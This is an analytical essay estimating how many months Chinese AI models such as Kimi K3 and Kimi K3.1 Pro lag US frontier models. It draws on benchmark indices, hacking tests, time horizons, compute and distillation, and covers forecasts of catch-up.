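When the British and American testing institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, they found it far behind the leading US models at hacking. It scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable US models completed it in six and seven.

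UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these scores into months, but earlier results allow a rough estimate. In CAISI's own July tests, GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent on ExploitBench, more than Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 was probably at least 2.8 months behind. CAISI had also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was released on 5 February. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, so it was probably no more than 5.3 months behind.

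A gap of 44 points can represent a lag of three to five months because US scores were rising very fast. GPT-5.5 came out only in April, and by July the leading US models scored an average of 35 points higher. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in one test and 24 per cent in the other, so the settings may have differed and the range is approximate.

The joint test had other limits. Because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their hacking tests, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based only on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. The institutes also switched off the US models' safeguards, so those models could do more in the test than the public can get them to do.

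Other early tests of Kimi K3's security skills gave mixed results. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-5.5 on one private benchmark, and that a tester found it worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of their benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned from US models' answers, and those models have safeguards that block advanced hacking requests.

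### Estimates by judgement

Some commentators estimated the lag without relying on a single index. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

Mowshowitz expected Kimi K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practical use, because benchmarks favour some skills and shallow tasks over deep ones, and because Moonshot AI ran all of its tests at maximum effort. That setting typically takes many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use on similar tests. Artificial Analysis found that the model was still slightly cheaper per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, which partly answers the concern about token use but doesn't show whether Kimi K3 is as useful in real work.

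Kimi K3 also seemed to Mowshowitz to be further behind in pre-training, where a model learns from huge amounts of text, than in post-training, where developers teach it to reason, use tools and follow instructions. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher Mowshowitz cites, estimated that the quality of its pre-training was about eight months behind. If that is right, post-training had made up some of the difference, and a test that depends on post-training would show a shorter lag.

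Kimi K3 is also much larger than earlier models, with 2.8 trillion parameters compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro and one trillion for its own predecessor. Mowshowitz thinks the increase in size explains many of the gains, and that it will be a while before Moonshot AI can make such a jump again. Larger models are a legitimate way to make progress, so the increase does not lengthen K3's lag on the day of release, but it is a reason not to expect the next Chinese model to close the gap by as much.

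Mowshowitz based his estimate of a six-month lag partly on the preliminary ECI score, which placed Kimi K3 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and exactly on the Chinese trend line. The September data instead placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which weakens that part of the case, though the doubts about practical use remain.

### Which July estimates held up

The ECI range of 4.4 to 5.3 months held up best. Lambert's three to five months overlaps with it, and Mowshowitz's minimum of four months is just below it. The longer estimate of 6.1 months, which scaling01 got by comparing the trend lines of both countries, needs revising. Epoch AI's line through the US record-holders reaches Kimi K3's September score in about the second week of February, five months before the model's release. That calculation uses only the US line, but the higher score would probably shorten scaling01's lag too.

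Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" fits the July Artificial Analysis index and the results Moonshot AI published, but not the ECI, FrontierMath or the hacking tests. Axios' claim was fair for front-end coding but wrong for AI in general, even by Moonshot AI's account.

Later Chinese releases suggest that Kimi K3 was not a fluke. Within a month, Alibaba and DeepSeek both released models that scored within about two points of it on the ECI.

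The Artificial Analysis figure can't be checked directly because the company rebuilt its index in October with more private tests. Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out the same month, and its lag again depends on the measure. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), the model took 93 days to reach the level of a closed US model on the Progress Index, but trailed the leaders by 11 to 12 points on the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index.

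These are the lags for Kimi K3, counted from its release on 16 July 2026. The hacking figure and the ECI figure that excludes "Pro" versions are conversions from published scores.

| Measure | Lag | What raises a model's standing |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end code | None (first place) | Web pages and apps that voters like |
| Artificial Analysis index, neighbouring models | 1.2–1.6 months | Agent tasks and short coding problems |
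| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months | The same skills, averaged over a country's successive models |
| ECI without "Pro" versions, neighbouring models | 2.8–4.4 months | Good results across many fields, especially on tests that still separate strong models |
| ECI, neighbouring models | 4.4–5.3 months | The same, compared with US models that include the most expensive versions |
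| ECI, trend lines (preliminary score) | 6.1 months | The same, averaged over a country's successive models |
| ExploitBench and earlier CAISI results | Roughly 3–5 months | Skill at hacking, with US safeguards switched off |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 months | Solving very hard mathematics problems |
| Lambert's judgement | 3–5 months | Overall impression from the release |
| Mowshowitz's judgement | At least 4 months, median 6 | Benchmark results, marked down for expected practical use |

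## Open, closed and unreleased models

Several widely quoted figures for China's lag come from studies that compared open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. In September 2026 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware reported this as a gap between China and the United States in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. NDTV did the same with the British AISI's estimate that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. After the release of Kimi K3, Interconnects wrote that "either the open-to-closed or American-to-Chinese" gap had shrunk, and gave one figure for both.

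The gap between US and Chinese models can differ from the gap between closed and open models, because some American models are open and some Chinese ones are closed. The two are easy to confuse because most leading models are either American and closed or Chinese and open. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found that most Chinese labs publish their models' code and weights. Epoch AI thought it unsurprising that its US-China gap closely resembled the gap between open and closed models.

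### American open models and closed Chinese ones

Epoch AI's data of May 2026 include all four combinations:

| Model | Country | Weights | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | US | Closed | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | China | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | China | Closed | 31 March 2026 | 149.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | US | Open | 5 August 2025 | 140.8 |

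OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, which scored nine points higher. A company's open model can therefore be much weaker than the best model it can build. Eleven days before gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba had released an open-weight model that scored 145.8 points, so a comparison limited to open models would have put the United States behind China that summer.

A year before, an American open model had briefly reached the frontier. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lag between open and closed models was zero for seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. Chinese models still lagged during this period, since Chinese developers had only recently caught up with GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 4.5 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

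Closed Chinese models have made less difference so far. Qwen3-Max, China's top scorer on the ECI in December 2025, was available only as a service, but it led Alibaba's best open-weight model by only 0.02 points. The gap was larger in mid-July 2026, when Qwen3.7-Max was the top Chinese model with 153.6 points. GLM-5.2, which CAISI considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, had 152.0. If Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, as it had earlier Max models, China's best closed model was about six weeks of progress ahead of GLM-5.2.

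Stanford's AI Index shows a similar difference in Arena votes. In March 2026, ByteDance's closed Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview was ten points ahead of GLM-5, the best open-weight model. That equals a little over a month of US progress on Arena, so the open-closed gap was the wider one here.

### Why Epoch AI found three, four and seven months

Epoch AI's figures differ in the opposite direction. Its two studies of open and closed models found average lags of three and four months, well below its seven-month average for China. All three use the ECI, but they count in different ways:

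| | US and China | Open and closed, October 2025 | Open and closed, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2023 to December 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 |
| When a model has caught up | Its score is within one point | The difference is not statistically significant | It beats the older model in at least 5% of recalculations |
| What the average covers | Days | Score levels | Days |
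| Average lag | 7 months | 3 months (3.5 before rounding) | 4 months |
| Average score gap | – | 7 points (90% interval 0–14) | 8 points (90% interval 7–11) |

The periods covered can't explain the October result, because that study also starts in 2023 and includes the 14 months it took to match GPT-4. Its looser test for catching up explains some of the difference. Llama 3.1-405B scored 128 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, which counts as level in the October study but would not under the one-point rule. Llama also accounts for some of the difference because, as a US open model, it could shorten the open lag but not the Chinese one.

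The October study also averages over scores instead of days. For each score on the index, Epoch AI measured how long after a closed model an open one reached it. It left out scores that no open model had reached, because they had no second date. The best open-weight model with a score, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, had about 140 points and GPT-5 had almost 150, so the average omits much of the lag that had not yet ended. The day-by-day method used for China includes unfinished lags, because they keep growing every day.

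Epoch AI thought the gap at the time probably looked larger than it was, because newer open models such as gpt-oss-120b did not yet have scores. It was right about the gap, because Alibaba's open-weight model from July 2025 scores almost four points above DeepSeek-R1 in the May 2026 data. But gpt-oss-120b was a poor example, as it scores more than a point below DeepSeek-R1.

### Six months under a stricter rule

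The May 2026 study leaves out the long time open models took to match GPT-4. It also uses a lenient rule for when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI draws a random sample of its benchmark results, recalculates every model's score, and repeats this many times. If the open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of the repetitions, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up.

Kimi K2.6 shows how much the estimated lag can depend on what counts as matching a US model. On 28 May 2026 it scored about two points less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. If it had to equal that score, it was at least six months behind. If winning one recalculation in 20 were enough, and Kimi K2.6 did so against Gemini 3 Pro and each of the US leaders that followed in December, its lag would run only from the release of stronger US models on 5 February and would be under four months.

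Epoch AI found an average lag of six months instead of four under a strict rule that requires the open model's score to be higher. The Chinese lag also averaged six months for January to August 2026 under the one-point rule, calculated from the September scores. The two gaps were therefore about the same size in 2026, and most of the difference between "four months" and "six months" comes from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up.

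The strict figure is the better guide to when a Chinese model probably matched a given American one. Under the lenient rule, a new model passes more easily when its score is less certain, so a model with few benchmark results can appear closer to the frontier than an equally good model with many.

### Mozilla's 4.4 months

The September 2026 edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* fits trends to METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It estimates that open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones.

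In Mozilla's fit, the horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model has a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks, the best open model has the same rate on tasks of about seven hours.

Mozilla also found that the horizon of open models doubled faster, every 3.9 months compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If so, the lag shrinks by 1.6 months each time the horizon doubles, and the 4.4 months is best read as the lag at one point on the trend lines. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction.

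Mozilla compares its result with Epoch AI's estimate of four months, which uses different data but also applies the lenient rule. It gives the ECI gap on 1 September as five points, or just over four months at 14 points a year. This is the gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, the leading Chinese and American models, so it isn't independent evidence for the US-China comparison. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware. In July, Mozilla had announced a gap of "just 3%", without converting it into time.

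The lag on some individual skills is longer than any of these averages. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a hacking lag of six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture.

### Three starting dates for Mythos Preview

All these lags start from a US model's release date, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview has more than one possible release date. Anthropic's staff could use a version of it starting on 24 February 2026, and selected partners got access on 7 April. The public got a different model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June.

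Hacking offers the best evidence on when a Chinese model caught up. UK AISI said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and warned that its July estimate of the open-weight lag could not be used to predict whether open models would make similar jumps. Kimi K3 did not, and it scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. But in December AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the same line as Mythos Preview. Unless Mythos 5 is worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, a Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability by October.

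| Starting date | Who gained access | Lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's staff | 7–8 months |
| 7 April 2026 | Selected partners | 6–7 months |
| 9 June 2026 | The public, through Fable 5 | 4–5 months |

The first and last dates are three and a half months apart, which is as long as the average lag in Epoch AI's October 2025 study. Which date to use depends on the purpose. February is the right starting point for measuring how far ahead American developers are. April is more useful for the defence of computer networks, because partners could then start using the model to look for flaws. June matters most to customers, although Fable 5 is an imperfect substitute for Mythos Preview in hacking because its safeguards make it refuse some requests.

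The evidence is weaker for abilities other than hacking. In September and October the best Chinese models still trailed the US leaders on the Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis indices, but neither result directly compares a Chinese model with Mythos Preview. A general comparison would require ECI scores for both Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI requires results from at least four benchmarks, which are hard to get for a model that few outsiders can test.

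### Models that companies keep to themselves

Mythos Preview is unusual only in that its internal date is public. Epoch AI warns that it may underestimate the gap between open and closed models, because the top closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest systems to limit risks or protect their business. Its May data list one Google DeepMind system, AI Co-Mathematician, as "Unreleased" and without a score. Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index includes many internal benchmarks, but too few results link the two versions for their scores to be directly comparable.

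Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the correction could go either way:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + US holding time − Chinese holding time

Suppose a Chinese model comes out six months after the US model it matches, and the US developer used its model internally for three and a half months before release. If the Chinese developer released its model at once, the real lag is nine and a half months. If it also waited three and a half months, the real lag is six months, the same as the public lag. If it waited six months, the real lag is three and a half months.

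There is little evidence on how long Chinese developers hold models before releasing them. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July, according to Interconnects. The eleven-day gap matters when comparing open and closed models, because Kimi K3 was not yet open-weight when the first estimates of its lag appeared. But it does not show how long Moonshot AI had been using the model internally. Luong describes a loop in which wide use of Chinese models helps developers improve them, which gives them a reason to release early. This is weak evidence that Chinese holding times are shorter than American ones, and it does not indicate how much shorter.

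### When a US delay looks like Chinese progress

Delaying a US release shortens the measured lag, even if Chinese developers work no faster. If a US company finishes and releases a model in January and a Chinese model matches it in July, the measured lag is six months. If the US company first spends three months on safety tests and releases the model in April, the measured lag is three months.

If US companies delay every model's release by three months, the measured lag drops by three months and then stays there. But if they delay each model longer than the last, the measured lag keeps falling, and on a chart this looks the same as China catching up.

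Government review can have the same effect. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The lag would shrink by up to a month if companies delayed releases for the review, but it would not change if they would have spent that time on their own tests anyway. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the framework reportedly does not cover open models so far, so any delay would mainly affect US models.

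In June 2026 the government went further and made Anthropic withdraw its strongest models. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) mentions that Fable and Mythos were withdrawn a month before Kimi K3's launch. Lawfare dates the order to 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, and the models' return to 1 July. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 while they were unavailable. A comparison with only the models customers could use that day would have shown a smaller score gap than a week earlier. GLM-5.2's lag in months would have been the same, because the US models it had matched were already half a year old.

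Delays in releasing US models may also slow Chinese developers that rely on distillation, because they can't train on a model's answers until it is released. A three-month US delay could then postpone the Chinese model as well, so the measured lag would fall by less than three months.

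## Forecasts of when China would catch up

Analysts usually forecast when China will match a particular US model by extending the trend line through the scores of China's record-setting models until it reaches the US model's score. This assumes that Chinese developers will keep improving at their past pace.

### When China reaches Mythos Preview's score

In July 2026 scaling01 forecast when China would catch up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, counting from the model's launch to selected partners on 7 April. Epoch AI had no score for the model, but Anthropic had published one on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). scaling01 converted that score to 161 points on Epoch's scale, with a 90 per cent interval from 158 to 166.

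scaling01 then extended three lines to 161. One runs through China's record-holders, whichever company built them, and the other two each follow a single developer.

| Trend line | Reaches 161 points on | Time after Mythos Preview | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's record-holders | 7 March 2027 | 11 months | 8.7–14.4 months |
| Moonshot AI | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 months | 7.1–10.6 months |
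| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 months | 6.6–12.5 months |

These dates contradict each other, because if Moonshot AI reaches 161 in December, China will have reached it by then and not in March. The lines differ because each is fitted to a different set of models. Moonshot AI and Z.ai were the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, which scaling01 names as a possible source of bias. Fast recent improvement is often partly luck, so the December dates may be too early.

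The intervals are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score. Moonshot AI's trend line rises by 13.8 points a year, so each point of error in that score moves the catch-up date by almost a month. Moonshot AI's lag would be six months if the true score was 158 and almost 13 months if it was 166.

The forecasts of nine to 11 months are much longer than Kimi K3's backward-looking lag on the same index, which scaling01 put at four to six months. Most of the difference is because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the US trend when it came out. If the US and Chinese trend lines were parallel and six months apart, six of the 11 months would be the usual gap between the countries, and the other five would be Mythos Preview's lead over the US trend.

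### How the forecast has turned out

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. StanislavKrym, a commenter in the forum discussion *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), gives the model's ECI score as 162. If that score is right, a Chinese model passed 161 six and a half months after Mythos Preview, one day before the earliest date in any of scaling01's intervals.

But Epoch AI had rescored the US models in the meantime. StanislavKrym notes that the first US model above 162 was GPT-5.5 Pro, which had only 159.4 points in Epoch AI's May data. Claude Fable 5's score also rose, from 160 in July to 162.5 in September. If Mythos Preview's score had risen similarly, it would now be about 163 or 164, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be a point or two short. On their current trend, Moonshot AI's models would gain that much in less than two months, so scaling01's forecast of late December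 still looks reasonable.

On its release day, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a backward-looking lag of six months, measured from GPT-5.5 Pro's release on 23 April. StanislavKrym points out that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, had put the best Chinese company about six months behind in mid-2026. In the scenario, the lag later falls to two months, but only after China steals an American model.

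US developers have also raised the score that Chinese models have to match. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scores 174 points, 12 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. When a Chinese model would reach 174 depends far more on the assumed pace than on today's scores. At Moonshot AI's old pace of 13.8 points a year, it would happen in early September 2027, ten months after Fable 5.2's release. At 25 points a year, the pace scaling01 found for Anthropic, it would happen five months after the release.

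### A month of lag is worth more when progress is faster

METR's time horizon shows what a lag means for the work a model can do. METR measures the length of each task by timing human experts as they do it. It then fits a curve to the model's results, which shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

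The frontier horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If both countries' horizons grow at the same rate, the ratio between them is

US horizon / Chinese horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

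| Lag | Ratio when doubling takes 7 months | Ratio when doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 months | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |

At the old pace, a Chinese model seven months behind could handle tasks half as long as the best US model could. At the new pace, it can handle tasks only about a quarter as long, so the difference in what the models can do grows even if the lag stays at seven months. The lag can also shrink without any change in relative ability. If Chinese models had always handled tasks half as long as US models could, their lag would have fallen from seven months to 3.6.

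These ratios are rough because METR's horizon covers mainly software tasks and relies largely on estimated human times for the longest ones. In the version of the test described in *Time Horizon 1.1*, people had completed only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

### METR's tests of Chinese models

In June 2025 METR published time horizons for six models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks and concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of independent work as frontier models from late 2024. METR doesn't give lags in months, so the table calculates them from the release dates in its data, comparing each Chinese model with the first US model that had a longer horizon.

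| Chinese model | Release | Horizon | First US model with a longer horizon | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 minutes | GPT-4, March 2023 | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 minutes | o1-preview, September 2024 | 3.5 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 minutes | o1, December 2024 | 6 months |

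Qwen2.5-72B's time horizon was slightly shorter than GPT-4's, although it scored 3.5 points higher on the ECI in Epoch AI's December 2025 data. It seems to have been much better at answering benchmark questions than at working through a task. Some of the difference may come from METR's testing, because METR had trouble running this model with a larger token budget.

DeepSeek-R1-0528 also looks worse if it has to be reliable. Its time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was under four minutes, shorter than that of DeepSeek's January model. OpenAI's o1-preview had passed that level eight and a half months earlier.

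These lags are all imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for DeepSeek-R1-0528's time horizon runs from 13 to 64 minutes, a gap equal to 16 months of progress at the old doubling time. METR also spent only about one working day trying to get the best performance from each model, less than it had spent on some earlier ones.

METR tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Its list of updates includes no other Chinese model between then and May 2026, so the ratio for today's models is inferred from other measures of the lag.

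*Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most Chinese models could match their US rivals in METR's tests if run twice, and would still cost less. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of two attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)², so a model with a 29 per cent chance per attempt would reach about 50 per cent.

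The formula assumes a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, even when the first has failed. METR's results suggest otherwise. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always solved roughly a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it had a 50 per cent chance of solving each of the rest, a second attempt would raise its overall success rate from 50 to 58 per cent, while the formula gives 75 per cent. Someone would also have to work out which attempt was right.

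### Why the US frontier sped up

A forecast also depends on why US progress has accelerated, because the cause may help Chinese developers too. Epoch AI dates a first acceleration to April 2024, when the record score on the ECI began rising 90 per cent faster. METR's time horizons show a 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models.

Progress may have sped up again since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase, with much uncertainty, to AI doing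 AI research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer offers a simpler explanation. Anthropic may just have got its gains from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but neither company has sped up twice.

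If reasoning training caused both accelerations, Chinese developers can use the same method, and one of them might speed up in the same way. If the cause was instead AI doing AI research, US companies have the advantage for now, because they have the best models and the most computing power to run them on. Chinese models would then reach past US scores when the trend predicts, but fall further behind the newest US models.

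### What chips and computing power can predict

Some analysts forecast the gap from the resources each country puts into AI. The United States has 74 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, according to a White House report cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Among larger companies, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

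US export controls are one reason for the difference. They have restricted sales to China of some chipmaking machines since 2019 and of the most advanced AI chips since 2022. The controls have had serious gaps. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) that reached Huawei through a Chinese intermediary. Longterm Wiki, summarising the RAND analyst Lennart Heim, puts the dies' combined computing power at about that of a million Nvidia H100 chips. Smuggled chips also add to China's supply, but their number is uncertain.

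*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Chinese planners expect to need ten years to catch up in chipmaking. It describes a strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts weaker models for that decade but keeps the gap to one or two years by smuggling chips and taking US technology. The essay suggests that the gap might be four or five years without these measures.

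The measured lag is much shorter than even one year, partly because a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them or running them for longer. It can also devote a larger share of its chips to one training run. If a US company has ten times as much computing power as a Chinese rival and uses 5 per cent of it to train its best model, the rival can match that training run with half of its own. The rival will then have much less left for experiments and customers, so the shortage affects those before it affects the best model's score. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more easily than a single training run.

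Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given score. If they cut it to a sixth every year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power would reach each score about 15 months later, regardless of how many years its country's chip factories were behind. A six-month lag would correspond to about 40 per cent of the rival's computing power. The spending figures suggest that Chinese developers have far less than that, so they must be concentrating their chips, using them more efficiently or getting help from US models, and are probably doing all three.

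For models above a certain size, more chips may not be a good substitute for better ones. The LessWrong version of Mowshowitz's review of Kimi K3 includes an argument that a model in Mythos's class probably needs newer memory or larger groups of closely linked chips. scaling01 mentions a rumour that Mythos has ten trillion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking results suggest that a Chinese developer may not need a model that large to match Mythos's abilities.

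Forecasts based on inputs have had mixed success. Heim expected Chinese models to match US ones on benchmarks in 2025. They came close in Arena's votes that February but were still months behind on the ECI at the end of the year. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, predicted in July 2025 that the gap would widen as export controls took effect. The average ECI lag did rise in 2026, from about four months to six, but faster progress at the US frontier could have caused this even without the controls.

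In the latest forecast of this kind, dated 27 November 2026, Ahmed warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, chip technology that is still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. At METR's current doubling time, an increase in the lag from six months to nine would raise the ratio of US to Chinese time horizons from 3.2 to 5.7.

### How much of the progress comes from distillation?

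Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers but not to its weights, so a paying customer can do it. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and four other Chinese companies of distilling US models since 2024. Osmonbekov reports that the agencies said the companies bought subscriptions in bulk and extracted "capabilities worth billions". China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Anthropic also says Chinese models are close to American ones because of "large-scale distillation attacks", Chinese talent and loopholes in the export controls. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and favours stricter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation.

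There is other evidence that Chinese researchers train on American models. The Reuters article *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that some used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train military systems. It is much harder to show how much distillation helps than to show that it happens. scaling01 believes distillation explains some of China's progress but says no outsider knows how much.

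One way to estimate the effect of distillation is to look for a sudden change in the pace of improvement. scaling01 found that leading Chinese developers had improved faster than US ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less computing power. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but so could the greater ease of repeating what others have already done, training for the skills that the index tests, or luck in a small sample of models. The ECI shows no such catch-up, which is at least as consistent with training for particular tests as with distillation.

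A better test of whether Chinese models depend on distillation is to compare their performance on skills that US companies restrict with their performance on other skills. US companies train their models to refuse many requests about hacking and about biological or chemical weapons, so a Chinese developer cannot easily copy those skills. Chinese models that depend on distillation should therefore be weakest there, and GLM-5.2 fits this prediction. Z.ai's own coding results put it close to Claude Opus 4.8, which was less than a month old, but in UK AISI's simulated network attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old.

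The six-month difference may have causes other than distillation, since Z.ai chose the coding tests and UK AISI chose the attacks. The attacks are also much longer, and Chinese models tend to do worse on long tasks of any kind. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since weakened the argument by matching Mythos 5 at hacking. Either Moonshot AI found a way round the refusals, or it can build hacking skills without much American help.

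### The case for Chinese efficiency

Osmonbekov's analysts attribute much of the progress to necessity. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group points to attention, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to all the others. The computation it requires rises steeply with the length of the text. Burke says Chinese developers found ways to make these calculations about ten times less complex because they could not afford to add more chips as US companies did.

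Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, says that Chinese models handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks the company tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of US models. US models keep an advantage on the most complex tasks. This is good evidence that Chinese models are cheap to use, but they could still be half a year behind.

Distillation can also make a developer look more efficient than it is. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million for one of its models, and the US agencies say that distillation let it understate the true cost. When a developer trains on data from an American model, its costs don't include what the American company spent to create that model. But distillation cannot explain designs that no US model had. *America First*, a newsletter essay, credits Chinese developers with several techniques that US companies have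 since adopted, although it says Kimi K3 certainly borrowed something from US models.

### If US companies slowed down

How China would fare during a US slowdown depends on how much of its progress comes from the United States. The US contributions that tilmanr and Schaeffer list include smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers returning from the United States, and the use of US models in Chinese research. They single out distillation because it may have a large effect and US companies could act against it.

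Suppose the US leads by 12 ECI points, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2, and Chinese models normally gain 14 points a year. If US progress slows, the time until China catches up is the lead divided by the difference between the two countries' annual gains.

| US pace during the slowdown | China keeps its full pace | China loses a quarter of its pace | China loses half of its pace |
|---|---|---|---|
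| No progress | 10 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| 7 points a year | 21 months | 41 months | Never |

If Chinese progress is entirely homegrown, a complete US pause could last about ten months before China caught up. If half of that progress depends on the United States and would stop during a pause, the pause could last almost two years. The published evidence on distillation does not rule out either case.

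But a US pause would not immediately end the American contribution to Chinese progress. Chinese developers could keep distilling Fable 5.2 until their own models were as good, and they could keep using smuggled chips. The right-hand columns therefore assume that the US also restricts access to its models and enforces its export controls. Without those measures, the left-hand column is the safer guide. If efficient methods explain most of Chinese progress, as Burke suggests, the left-hand column is the better guide even with those measures in place.

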